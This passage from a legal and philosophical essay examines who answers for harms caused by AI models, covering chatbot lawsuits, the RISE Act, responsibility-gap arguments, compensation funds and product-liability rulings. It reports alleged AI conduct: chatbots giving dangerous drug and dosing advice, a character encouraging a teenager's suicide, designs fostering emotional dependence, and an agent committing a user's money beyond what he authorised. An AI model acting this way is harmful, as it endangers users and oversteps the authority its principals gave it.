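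Other suits raise the same issue. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026) reports that a family alleges ChatGPT recommended a mixture of Xanax and kratom to a student who died of an overdose. In Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that the chatbot designed a schedule for tapering off her anti-seizure medicine. A doctor had presumably prescribed the medicine, but by the parents' account no doctor was involved in the decision to reduce it.

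Etkin and Joralemon conclude that once it is foreseeable that patients take advice from chatbots, a doctor who never asks about it may fall below the standard of care. They recommend a short question at intake. In a survey of nearly 1,700 American doctors, 29 per cent said that no patient had ever disclosed using AI, while 30 per cent believed that most of their patients used it. Asking takes a few seconds and might reveal that a patient has stopped taking a prescribed drug. But the duty would make doctors answerable for a tool they never chose, and it would not excuse the developer, who cannot reasonably rely on a doctor whom the patient may not see for months.

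### The programmer who reviews a model's code

A programmer who accepts AI-written code resembles the doctor in some ways. The programmer has training that the eventual victim lacks, knows what the program is for, and can reject the model's output. But courts would have difficulty calling the programmer a learned intermediary, because the rule applies to prescription products, which coding models are not. Most programmers also have no state licence and no direct relationship with the people their programs affect.

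A more basic difference is the warning's purpose. A doctor who learns that a drug can damage the liver tells the patient, who can refuse it. A programmer who learns that a model often confuses milligrams with micrograms has to find and remove the mistake, because a warning is no use to a patient who cannot inspect a pump's code. The key question is whether the programmer was "in a position to reduce the risks", in the Restatement's phrase, and that depends on the time available, the amount of code and the quality of the tests.

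The sophisticated-intermediary defence fits better, with the pump maker as the knowledgeable buyer. Every competent software company knows that models write faulty code, so an AI developer could say that a general warning would have added nothing. But under *Webb*, the buyer must know or have reason to know of the *specific* danger. A developer whose own tests showed frequent mistakes with drug units could not rely on the industry's general awareness that models err. The defence also concerns warnings, so the patient could still argue that the model was defectively designed.

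The volume of code also affects who is responsible. A programmer who writes 100 lines a day can have a colleague read all of them. If a model produces 5,000 lines a day for the same programmer, the colleague can't read them all as carefully in a day, so the company must rely on automated tests. Responsibility then belongs more naturally to the company that chose that pace than to the programmer who accepted the code.

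### The RISE Act

On 12 June 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, or RISE Act, which would put a version of this view into federal law. Its central clause would make a developer immune from civil liability for errors that its AI product makes when a "learned professional" uses it to serve a client.

A learned professional must have specialised training, hold a licence or other official authorisation, owe clients a duty of care, and exercise independent judgement when using tools. "Developer" covers anyone who trains or modifies an AI product or sells it under their own name, so many deployers would qualify. An "error" includes a false, misleading or incomplete output that a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm. The harm must be of a kind for which a negligent developer would otherwise be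 liable.

To get the immunity, a developer would have to publish two documents before deployment and keep them current. The model card describes the training data, the tests, the intended uses and the limitations. The model specification contains the instructions that shape the product's behaviour, including hidden prompts, any guiding "constitution" and the guidance given to human raters. Developers could black out trade secrets unrelated to safety if they justified each redaction in writing. They would also have to give professionals clear documentation of known failures and suitable uses.

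The immunity has limits:

- It would not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct.
- A developer would have 30 days to update its documents after releasing a new version or discovering a serious new kind of failure. If it missed the deadline, it would lose the immunity only where the delay caused a later harm.
- The act would override state law on the immune claims, but not on fraud, knowing misrepresentation or uses outside professional work.

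The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee on the day Lummis introduced it. It was supposed to take effect on 1 December 2025. If it is still pending, it faces the same January 2027 deadline as the AI LEAD Act.

The bill goes well beyond the learned-intermediary rule, under which a drug maker that warns doctors perfectly can still face a claim over a defective design. A developer that published the required documents would be immune from that claim too, even if a cheap safeguard would have prevented the injury. In *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), the senator defended exchanging immunity for disclosure by saying that professionals need the disclosures to choose their tools well, and that they are "ultimately responsible" for the advice they give. The disclosures would be valuable, since few doctors can now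 find out what a hospital model's hidden instructions contain.

One objection is that the bill moves the risk from developers to professionals. Whether it does depends partly on state law. Suppose a patient loses $2 million, and a jury would blame a careless developer for 70 per cent of the loss and a careless doctor for 30 per cent, but the developer is immune. In a state that holds each defendant liable for the whole loss, the doctor or the doctor's insurer would pay all $2 million. In a state where defendants pay only their own share, and where jurors may assign a share to an immune company, the doctor would pay $600,000 and the patient would not recover the other $1.4 million. If the doctor was careful and could not have found the error, the patient might recover nothing, even though the developer was careless.

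Supporters could reply that hospitals would then demand better terms or safer products before buying. Large hospital groups might manage that, but a family doctor who subscribes to a model on the developer's standard terms doesn't have the leverage, and the patient has no part in the purchase.

### Experts in the pump cases

In case A, where the compiler mistranslated correct code, the experts are the pump maker's engineers. On this view, their company is responsible if ordinary testing would have exposed the overdose. That alone would not excuse the compiler maker, because the fault lies in what the compiler did, and the rules about learned or sophisticated intermediaries deal with warnings. If the compiler maker had published the bug, it could at least answer a warning claim by showing that it had told the people able to avoid the bug.

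The view is simplest in case B because the programmer, who is the expert, also made the mistake, and the compiler translated it faithfully.

In case C the programmer accepted faulty code from an AI model. The pump maker would be responsible for the programmer's review, which is fair if a standard test of the maximum dose would have caught the fault. The RISE Act would probably not protect the AI developer, because an ordinary programmer has no licence and, as the pump maker's employee, may have no client as the bill defines the term.

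Supporters of this view seem to have their best argument in Case D. The nurse had professional training and access to the prescription, but she entered a chatbot's figure without checking it against the prescription. She and the hospital would be the main defendants. Yet *Mazur* suggests that a court might not accept a nurse as a learned intermediary, and even if it did, the patient could still claim that the chatbot's design was defective. The RISE Act could block that claim if the developer had published its documents, but only if the nurse met the Act's definition of a professional, which requires her to exercise independent judgement when using tools. The more blindly she copied the dose, the more easily the patient could argue that she had exercised none and that the developer was therefore not immune.

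No expert relied on the chatbot in case E, where the attacker used its help to harm the patient. Hospital staff might be negligent if they ignored an alarm, but they had no chance to judge the chatbot's answers. The RISE Act would not apply even if the attacker were a licensed nurse, because poisoning a patient is not a professional service.

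## The view that some harms leave no one responsible

A fourth view holds that nobody is responsible for some harms where the user, the developer and the expert all have a good excuse. For example, a chatbot might get one patient's dose wrong even though the nurse followed hospital policy in consulting it, the hospital had checked it before buying it, and the developer had tested it on thousands of dosing questions. Some supporters of this view mean that a culprit exists but nobody can find them or make them answer, while others mean that there is no culprit.

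### Four barriers to accountability

In a 1996 essay, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum started from Joel Feinberg's idea that people are to blame for a harm if their faulty conduct caused it. She warned that computers could hide who is to blame by obscuring both the fault and the cause. She named four barriers to accountability: many hands, bugs, blaming the computer, and ownership without liability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), which Nissenbaum wrote with Cooper, Laufer and others, extended her account to machine learning.

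The problem of many hands arises when so many people contribute to a system that nobody can tell whose mistake caused the harm. A compiler such as GCC has had many contributors, and a pump's software also depends on other programs and on hardware. But compiler developers usually keep a record of their changes. An engineer who finds a mistranslation can run the same code through older versions of the compiler until the error disappears, to find the change that introduced it.

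AI models rarely leave such a clear trail. One group chooses the data, another the type of model, and another the test for picking the best version, and they may repeat these steps many times. They may also start from a model that another company trained for general use. A wrong dose could result from gaps in the data, how the developer refined the model's answers, the deployer's instructions or a mixture of these. Cooper and colleagues still regard tracing harm through another company's model as "an addressable technical challenge".

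Bugs become a barrier to accountability when people treat them as natural hazards for which nobody answers. This excuse is somewhat plausible for compilers, since nearly all of them contain bugs, but it becomes less so as tools improve. Once a standard test catches a kind of mistranslation, a company that skips the test looks careless. The excuse is more plausible for AI models, because they work statistically and even the best make some errors. Cooper and colleagues imagine a model that detects skin cancer with 94 per cent accuracy. When it misses a tumour, its developer can say that it is performing as promised. If its accuracy later drops, the developer can blame a bug. Either way, nobody answers for the missed cancer, although people chose the training data and decided that 94 per cent was good enough.

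Nissenbaum compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting, which helps cause the death but intends nothing. When programmers blame a compiler, they usually mean that the people who wrote it got something wrong. It is easier to make the mistake of blaming the tool itself when the tool is an AI model, which people often describe as deciding or lying. California's AB 316 bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that it caused the harm autonomously.

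A company can also shift blame to the person using its system. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, use Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which a person takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. Their example is a Tesla driver who pleaded no contest to vehicular manslaughter after a fatal crash with Autopilot on. The example is debatable because drivers must supervise Autopilot, which is a driver-assistance system. A clearer example would be a nurse who had to approve hundreds of chatbot answers in a shift.

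Ownership without liability means that a company keeps strong property rights in its software while disclaiming responsibility for it, as companies do in many software licences. These rights can also keep outsiders from finding the cause of a harm. Anyone can look for an error in GCC's source code, but a developer that keeps its model private can cite trade secrets to refuse an independent audit.

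People can weaken these barriers. Cooper and colleagues point out that many computer scientists developed ways to correct discrimination by AI models instead of dismissing it as an inherent limitation. The barriers also presuppose that somebody did something wrong, which the philosopher Andreas Matthias denies for certain machines.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, begins with ordinary machines. People who use a machine according to its manual answer for the results, and the manufacturer answers if the machine does something the manual does not allow for. Someone who burns down their house with a candle has only themselves to blame, but if the candle explodes, the fault is the maker's. In each case responsibility goes with control. The argument about learning machines then runs roughly as follows:

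1. A person deserves blame for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control to prevent it.
2. Some machines keep learning while in use, so their makers cannot predict or control everything they do.
3. The people who operate these machines cannot do so either.
4. Nobody else is in a better position.
5. So nobody deserves blame for some of what these machines do.

In one of Matthias's imagined examples, a robot dog learns to gallop because this saves battery power, and then runs into a small child. The manufacturer did not program the gallop, and the parents did not ask for it.

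Matthias contrasts such machines with a program in the language C, whose programmer writes every statement and can find and correct any error. A compiler is normally such a program, so on this account there is no responsibility gap when it mistranslates code. But the contrast is less sharp than Matthias makes it, because the compiler engineer whose bug survived 18 months of continuous testing did not foresee it either. If lack of foresight excuses the maker of a learning machine, it should sometimes excuse a compiler maker too.

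The second premise is also weaker for most chatbots than for the robot dog. Developers usually finish training a version of a model before they release it, so they can test the same version that the nurse will use. They cannot test every possible prompt, though. Martin Hilbert estimates in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* that the number of possible full-length prompts for GPT-4 is a 1 followed by about 640,000 zeros. Researchers can now interpret parts of a trained model, but they cannot predict how it will answer every question.

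Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. Suppose such a weapon kills soldiers who are trying to surrender. Sparrow argued that the programmers could not have predicted the attack, the commander did not choose it, and nobody can meaningfully punish a machine. He concluded that armies should not use these weapons, because a just war requires someone to answer for the deaths. By the same reasoning, a hospital would not use chatbots in dosing decisions until it knew who would answer for a mistake. Matthias instead thinks that society cannot do without learning machines and must find a way to deal with the gap in responsibility.

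Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, think that Matthias described only one of four gaps.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame | A crash involving an automated car that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their own decisions | A doctor who cannot tell a patient the reasons for an AI-assisted diagnosis |
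| Public accountability | Officials who can explain decisions to the public | A welfare agency whose contractor will not disclose why its software failed |
| Active responsibility | People who recognise a duty to prevent harm and act on it | Engineers who think only about the technical benefits of their system |

These gaps in responsibility are older than AI, since large companies and bureaucracies have long caused harms that no individual could have foreseen. But not every unforeseen harm leaves a gap, because engineers surprised by an injury still deserve blame if they never looked for the danger.

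### Doubts about the gap

Daniel Tigard argues that there is no gap, because responsibility takes several forms. Even when nobody seems to deserve blame for an injury, people can demand that a developer explain it and do better. Peter Königs challenges defenders of the gap to say exactly when it arises and why it should worry anyone.

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept that AI may create gaps in blame but see nothing new in them. Bridges sometimes collapse although nobody is at fault, and society accepts this if the builders took all reasonable precautions. Simpson and Müller would accept AI failures on similar terms, provided the risk to each person was as low as technically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this assumes an answer to the question in dispute. Engineers broadly agree on what reasonable care for a bridge involves, but nobody has settled what it involves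 for an AI model. That is a good reply for now, but it describes a missing standard, which courts and engineers can supply, rather than the permanent gap Matthias had in mind.

John Danaher argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. People sometimes face tragic choices, in which every option wrongs someone. If two patients need the last available pump, whoever chooses between them may feel guilty for years. Handing the decision to a machine could spare a person that guilt. But whoever set the machine's criteria would still have made part of the choice. Danaher's argument does not cover a tenfold overdose, because there was a right dose and the patient should have received it.

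### Blame for releasing an unpredictable tool

Another reply is that people who knowingly release an unpredictable tool deserve blame for it. A manufacturer should expect collisions if its toy can change how it runs while small children are nearby, even if it never imagined the toy would gallop. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a company might be responsible for selling a learning machine without advertising its dangers, but he sets this aside as "a different point", though it may be the one that matters most to the injured child's parents.

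Hilbert develops this reply by tracing responsibility through five layers of human intention. People choose the training objective, train the model, deploy it, give it instructions as users, and monitor the results. Each person's responsibility depends on how specifically they intended the output and on what they knew or should have known about the danger. Responsibility could not be traced to people only if a system replaced its objectives with ones that did not derive from human choices. According to Hilbert, no existing system can do that.

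Hilbert compares an AI model to a die with an enormous number of sides. Suppose a manufacturer sells a device that injures its user if an ordinary die inside it comes up six five times in a row, a chance of 1 in 7,776. The manufacturer cannot know which customers will be hurt, but if a million customers each use the device once, it should expect about 130 injuries. The manufacturer chose a design with that risk, so the randomness does not excuse it.

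Matthias rejects statistical answers of this kind, because knowing how often elevators work well does not guarantee that a particular one will. That is true, but people can deserve blame for imposing a risk as well as for causing a particular injury. A driver who speeds past a school deserves blame even though nobody could have predicted which child would step into the road.

The reply works less well when the release was justified. A dosing model might prevent 1,000 overdoses a year and cause ten. If its developer has taken every reasonable precaution and hospitals know the risk, releasing the model was right, and nobody deserves blame for the ten overdoses, which resemble the known side effects of a careful treatment.

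Hilbert offers some evidence that developers have more control than they may admit. On one test of how well models avoid emotional grooming and manipulation, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 8 per cent, GPT-5.2 scored 90 per cent and the later GPT-5.4 scored 77 per cent. Hilbert, who has testified as an expert in litigation over social media algorithms and AI, concludes that low scores reflect commercial choices, not technical limits. The drop to 77 per cent supports this better than the earlier rise does, because OpenAI had already built a model that scored higher. It may not have been able to do so when it released GPT-4o.

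Tracing intentions also only identifies people to question. Choosing to train a model to predict the next word is in itself no more blameworthy than choosing to make a car, so a court would still have to ask what each person could have foreseen and prevented.

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, uses the logs of AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, to work out who is responsible. In a case that The New York Times reported, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship. Heyneman had not chosen the sponsorship, and the developer had presumably not foreseen it, so the case looks like a responsibility gap. Yao would use the log to find where the agent went beyond what Heyneman had authorised. The log could also show whether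 the agent asked him to confirm before committing his money. If the developer had built in no such check, the developer would be hard to call blameless, because unwanted spending is an obvious danger of letting a machine negotiate.

### Paying victims without finding fault

Blame and compensation are separate questions. Cooper and colleagues call people accountable when they answer for a wrong and liable when they compensate the victim. Under strict liability, a company sometimes owes money for an injury that was nobody's fault. Matthias discusses moral responsibility and legal liability together and concludes that makers of learning machines sometimes bear neither. But the premise about knowledge and control supports only the conclusion about blame. Matthias notes in a footnote that societies already spread the cost of blameless accidents through taxes and insurance.

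A responsibility gap can therefore exist without an accountability gap, as when nobody deserves blame for an overdose but the pump maker pays for it. The reverse can also happen, when somebody is to blame but the patient cannot prove it.

Mukherjee and Chang describe an "enterprise responsibility gap", in which a company profits from an AI system but escapes liability because nobody can trace the harm to a decision. In their example, a hiring system's bias might have come from the training data, the employer's settings or the system's own adaptation. Yet they acknowledge that under American discrimination law, an employer can be liable for a tool's discriminatory effects even if a vendor built the tool. Where liability depends on effects, the victim does not need to trace the bias to its source.

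Under product liability, a patient hurt by a chatbot's rare error usually bears the loss if a jury finds no defect. A no-fault fund could pay that patient. The best-known American example is the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, which Congress created in 1986. An excise tax on each dose of a covered vaccine funds it. People who believe a vaccine injured them must generally bring a claim against the government before they can sue the manufacturer, but they do not have to prove a defect or carelessness in that claim. For listed injuries that appear within a set time, the law presumes the vaccine was the cause unless the government shows otherwise. Hilbert reports that about 60 per cent of awards come from settlements in which the government makes no finding that the vaccine caused the injury.

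Mukherjee and Chang propose a similar programme in each sector for widespread but less serious AI harms. For dangerous uses they suggest strict liability, reduced for companies that can show careful testing and monitoring. Hilbert would use pooled funds to supplement claims based on fault, and also points to the common insurance fund that American nuclear operators must pay into.

The vaccine programme would be hard to copy for AI in general. A vaccine is a defined product that people receive on a recorded date, and officials can list its likely injuries. A general-purpose chatbot might contribute to an overdose, a lost job or a ruined investment, and the user may have followed only part of its advice. A fund limited to dosing errors in hospitals would be more practical, because hospitals already record doses and their effects. Vaccines also protect people who do not receive them, which is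 a good reason to share the cost of injuries widely, but many commercial uses of AI offer no such benefit.

A fund could also weaken the incentive to prevent harm. Suppose two developers have the same number of users, but one causes two serious injuries a year and the other eight, at $5 million each. A flat tax that covered the $50 million total would charge each developer $25 million. If the more dangerous developer prevented one injury, the total would fall by $5 million, but its own bill would fall by only $2.5 million. Charging developers according to their records would solve this problem, but somebody would have to decide which developer's model caused each injury, which is one of the inquiries a fund is meant to avoid.

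Paying a patient also does not explain what happened. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against "legal solutionism", the belief that new legal rules alone can close every gap. A settlement without a finding about the cause is quick, but it may leave other hospitals with the same fault. A fund for AI could reduce this problem by requiring developers to investigate each injury and publish what they find.

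### Gaps in the pump cases

Case A, in which the compiler mistranslates correct code, creates no responsibility gap on Matthias's account, because people wrote the compiler line by line. But its developers may deserve no blame if they tested it well and the bug was obscure. The pump maker would still have to pay for harm caused by a defective pump.

In case B a programmer made the mistake. If many people worked on the software, it could be hard to find out which one, but the patient does not need to know, because the pump maker answers for all of them.

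An AI model wrote the faulty code in case C, and its developer may not have been able to predict that particular fault. But the pump maker's programmers could read and test the code before it reached a patient, so they regained the control that Matthias thinks makers of learning machines lose. The fault leaves no one to blame only if neither the developer's tests nor a reasonable review would have revealed it, and even then the pump maker would pay.

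The nurse in case D followed a chatbot's wrong answer. If she had no time to check it, her hospital may deserve the blame for overworking her. If she, the hospital and the developer all took reasonable care, probably nobody deserves blame. The patient might also recover no damages in the United States. A no-fault fund would help this patient more than it would help anyone in the other four cases.

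The attacker in case E is plainly to blame, so there is no responsibility gap even if the developer did nothing wrong. The patient or their family could still face an accountability gap if the attacker had no money and the developer was not liable. Anyone designing a fund for AI injuries would have to decide whether it should cover crimes that a model made easier.

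## Whether software and AI models count as products

An injured patient who cannot prove carelessness may still win under strict liability. American courts apply strict liability only to products, not to services such as a doctor's advice or ideas such as the contents of a book. The European Union lists software as a product, while American courts are still deciding case by case whether it is one.

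A patient can sue a chatbot's developer for negligence whether or not the chatbot is a product, and in most states a product claim over design also depends largely on what was reasonable. But a product claim lets the patient allege a manufacturing defect as well, and in California it can shift the burden of proof on design to the maker. It also makes the duty of care harder to dispute, because a manufacturer clearly owes one to its users, while a company providing a service may argue that it does not.

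Section 19 of the Restatement (Third) defines a product as tangible personal property that a business distributes commercially for use or consumption. Other things, such as electricity, count if they are distributed and used in a similar enough way. Services do not count. The drafters took no position on software in 1998, but they noted that contract law treated mass-market software as goods and software written for a single customer as a service.

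### Charts, mushrooms and a risk score

In *Aetna v. Jeppesen* (1981), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled that a chart for airline pilots was a defective product. In November 1964, an airliner had crashed on its approach to Las Vegas, killing all 29 people on board. The airline used charts from Jeppesen, which turned the government's landing procedures into drawings for pilots. The Las Vegas chart showed the approach from above and from the side. Every printed figure was correct, but the two drawings appeared to use the same scale, even though one covered fifteen miles and the other three.

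The same court went further in *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985). In 1973, a plane had hit a mountain near Cold Bay, Alaska, killing all six people on board. The court upheld strict liability against Jeppesen, even though the error was in the government's procedure, because Jeppesen had converted the procedure into a chart and sold it. If a court accepts that an AI model is a product, it could apply similar reasoning to a developer whose model repeats a mistake from a medical website.

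In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the Ninth Circuit held that the ideas in a book were not a product, though the paper and binding might be. Two people had picked and eaten wild mushrooms after checking them against *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, and both needed liver transplants. The court worried that strict liability would deter people from sharing ideas. It distinguished the guide from aeronautical charts, comparing a chart to a compass and the guide to a book about how to use one. It also remarked that software might be a product if it "fails to yield the result for which it was designed". The remark was not part of the decision and is not binding, but lawyers have quoted it ever since.

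Comparing a chart to a compass is not entirely convincing, because a reader who checks a mushroom against a photograph before eating it relies on the book much as a pilot relies on a chart. A better distinction is that a chart presents technical data for people to follow almost mechanically, and an error in it is usually unambiguous. Even so, the Restatement's drafters thought it better to treat a false chart as a misrepresentation than as a defective product.

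A chatbot's answer about a dose partly resembles both a chart and a textbook. The nurse in case D wanted a number to enter into a pump, which is close to reading a chart. But the number came in a paragraph of ordinary English, perhaps with reasons and qualifications, and she could have questioned it as she might question a textbook.

In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a mother sued over a formula that New Jersey courts used to estimate the risk of releasing defendants before trial. A judge had used it when releasing a man who then allegedly killed her son. The federal appeals court in Philadelphia held that the formula was not a product because nobody distributed it commercially and because its output was information and guidance, which the court did not consider "remotely analogous" to tangible property. The decision is not binding precedent. A developer that sells access to its model could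 not rely on the first reason but might be able to rely on the second, since much of what a chatbot produces is guidance.

### Judging an app one feature at a time

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers took a different approach in *In re Social Media Adolescent Addiction* (N.D. Cal. 2023). Hundreds of young people and their families had sued the companies behind Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and Snapchat, alleging that the platforms were designed to addict children. The companies argued that their platforms were services, and the plaintiffs that they were products. Gonzalez Rogers rejected both positions and asked whether each challenged feature resembled something in a tangible product or was closer to ideas and expression.

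| Feature | Ruling | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak age checks and parental controls | Product claim may proceed | They resemble the child locks on medicine bottles and televisions |
| No optional limits on screen time | Product claim may proceed | Such limits resemble timers and alarms |
| Filters that alter a user's appearance | Product claim may proceed | A filter is a tool for making content, not content itself |
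| Recommendation algorithms and endless feeds | Section 230 bars the design claim | A fix would change which of other people's posts the platform publishes |
| Timing of the companies' own notifications | The First Amendment bars the design claim | A fix would change when and how much the companies publish |

She dismissed several broader arguments. The plaintiffs said the apps were tangible because they make phones buzz, but she answered that the phone buzzes, not the app. They pointed out that the companies employ "product managers", but she said a job title does not settle the question. They also relied on contract cases that treat software as goods. She thought the analogy might be workable, but the plaintiffs had cited decisions from the 1980s without explaining how a modern platform resembled the software in them.

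Her method suits an app with many separable parts, but it is harder to apply to a chatbot, where the feature that causes the harm may be the answer itself.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The first major test for a chatbot came in Florida, where Megan Garcia sued over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III. According to her complaint, he was 14 when he downloaded Character.AI, an app for talking with chatbot "characters", in April 2023. He talked mostly to characters based on the television series *Game of Thrones*, some of which exchanged romantic and sexual messages with him. She alleged that he became addicted within a couple of months, withdrew from his family and left the school basketball team, and that his therapist, who did not know about the app, blamed social media.

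His parents took away his phone in February 2024. Five days later he found it and told a character that he could "come home" to her right away. The character encouraged him to do so, and he died by suicide moments later. Garcia alleged that he had not understood that the character was not real.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida allowed most of Garcia's claims to continue. Florida follows section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, which does not define "product", so Judge Anne Conway looked to other decisions. She relied heavily on a Florida trial court's ruling that the Lyft app was a product. In that case, a Lyft driver had struck someone, and the victim blamed the app's design for distracting the driver.

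Conway then separated the app's design from the ideas it expressed. Garcia's complaints about design included the lack of age checks, the lack of a way to report problems or exclude indecent material, and the human mannerisms the company had given its characters. Her complaints about content included sexual messages and remarks about suicide. Conway held that the app was a product to the extent that the claims arose from its design. She reasoned that although the conversations had harmed Sewell, the alleged design defects had made them possible.

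That last step is too broad if courts apply it without limits. Almost any harmful content reaches its audience through some design choice, so a careful lawyer could turn most complaints about content into complaints about design. The human mannerisms are hard to classify because a character's "Uhm" is both a design choice by the company and part of the text that the model writes.

In his blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Eric Goldman calls the distinction illusory. He argues that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does, and that design is part of a developer's expression. He also argued that the lack of age checks could never be a defect, because the First Amendment barred the government from requiring them online. That argument weakened in June 2025, when the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on websites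 with a large amount of sexual material. His point about the distinction is stronger, but it doesn't apply equally to every feature, since a company can add a button for reporting problems without changing its chatbot's output.

### What the ruling established

Because the defendants had filed motions to dismiss, Conway had to assume that the facts in Garcia's complaint were true and decide whether they would support a valid claim. Her ruling allowed Garcia to go on to gather evidence, but it did not establish that Character.AI was defective or that it caused Sewell's death. Conway could even have reconsidered her conclusion that the app was a product once she had evidence about how it worked. Other judges do not have to follow a trial court's ruling, although lawyers can cite it to persuade them.

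The defendants asked to appeal early, and Conway refused on 15 July 2025, according to Rinkerman (2026), in *Is Your AI a "Guilty Party" in Civil and Criminal Cases?*. The parties announced a settlement on 7 January 2026, mostly on undisclosed terms. The case therefore ended without a trial or an appeal on the product question. (Conway had also let Garcia proceed against Google as an alleged supplier of components.)

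### Other people's words

Developers have two federal defences based on content, and either could defeat a claim even if a state court called the chatbot a product. The first, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. For example, a social media company can use it when a user's post causes harm.

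Section 230 does not protect a service that helps create the harmful material. In an earlier case that Gonzalez Rogers discussed, a website for finding roommates required users to answer questions about matters such as family status. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not protect the questions, because the site had written them, but did protect a blank box for additional comments, which was a neutral tool.

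A chatbot's answer looks more like the questions a website writes itself than the blank box its users fill in. If a chatbot gives a nurse the wrong dose, no other person wrote that answer. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have both said that it does not cover what generative AI produces. A developer would have a better argument for immunity if its chatbot only quoted a web page accurately or repeated what the user had typed.

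In *Joshi v. OpenAI*, the family of a man killed in a shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. Rinkerman notes that the family's lawyers argued against a Section 230 defence in their complaint, before OpenAI had raised one. They also argued that ChatGPT is a product partly because OpenAI calls it one, which is unlikely to persuade a judge who shares Gonzalez Rogers's view of labels. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the suit, saying it could not have known what the gunman planned.

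### The developer's own words

If Section 230 fails because the developer's own system produced the answer, the developer can turn to the First Amendment and argue that the answer is protected speech. Character Technologies argued that its users had a right to receive what its characters wrote. Conway agreed that the company could rely on its users' rights. But she found that its lawyers had compared chatbots to video games and social media without explaining why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI model behind most chatbots.)

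Conway drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's opinion in a 2024 social media case. Barrett suggested that a company makes an expressive choice when it writes a rule for removing certain posts, but perhaps not when it leaves the decision to an AI model. Conway thought Character.AI's output was closer to the second situation. She was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech at that stage, so she could still decide otherwise later.

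Goldman thinks this is plainly wrong, because speech is stringing words together. He thinks a court could reasonably ask who is speaking, but not whether there is speech. His argument is the stronger one for most chatbot answers, at least from the reader's side. Someone who asks a chatbot to explain an election has an interest in hearing the answer without government interference, regardless of who or what wrote it.

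Calling the output speech would not end every claim, though, since people can sue over defamation, which is also speech. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the US Supreme Court let states hold publishers liable for defaming private individuals, but only if the publishers were at fault. A court could take the same approach to chatbots, allowing negligence claims over harmful answers while barring strict liability. Classifying a chatbot as a product would then do little to help someone injured by an answer alone.

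*Walters v. OpenAI* (2025) shows how a court may treat a claim based on the words a chatbot produces. A journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and its summary wrongly described Mark Walters, a radio host, as a defendant accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. Walters sued for defamation in Georgia. On 19 May 2025, two days before the ruling in *Garcia*, a state judge decided the case for OpenAI without a trial. She held that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the statement as fact. The journalist had been warned that ChatGPT could make mistakes, he had access to the real complaint, and he soon confirmed that the story was false. Walters also failed to show that OpenAI was at fault or that he had suffered any damage.

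The Walters ruling helps developers less in an injury case. The journalist did not believe the answer or publish it, whereas the nurse in case D acted on the answer she got. Walters's claim was also for defamation, so the judge had no reason to decide whether ChatGPT was a product.

### The California cases and the first verdict

The largest group of chatbot suits is in California. On 3 February 2026, in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), Judge Stephen Murphy of the Superior Court of California coordinated twelve suits against OpenAI as proceeding JCCP 5431. OpenAI supported coordination, and two plaintiffs opposed it. Murphy recommended San Francisco as the site and paused the cases, including any challenges to the complaints, until a coordination judge took over. Although the proceeding's name includes "Product Liability", he did not consider whether ChatGPT is a product.

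Five of the first eight suits concern deaths, and the youngest person who died was 16, according to the plaintiffs' motion quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to create emotional dependence by remembering intimate details, acting human and habitually agreeing with users. In *Raine v. OpenAI, Inc.*, the 16-year-old's parents claim both strict liability and negligence, each for the design and for failure to warn. Kang's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI denies responsibility and blames the boy's misuse of ChatGPT.

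The coordination judge will find California's trial courts divided. In *K.G.M. v. Meta*, a young user claimed that social media platforms had addicted her. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* describes how the trial judge dismissed her product claims because nobody can touch a platform and everyone uses it differently. The judge thought courts had developed product law for older problems, and that negligence, being more flexible, suited the new technology better. The user's negligence claim survived, and in March 2026 a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features.

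Another California judge reached a different result in *Neville v. Snap*, a lawsuit by families whose children died after buying fentanyl through Snapchat. The judge called the choice between product and service a "false dichotomy" and let the product claims continue. Courts have also split over the Uber app. Two California courts treated it as part of a transport service, while a federal court applying California law called it a product.

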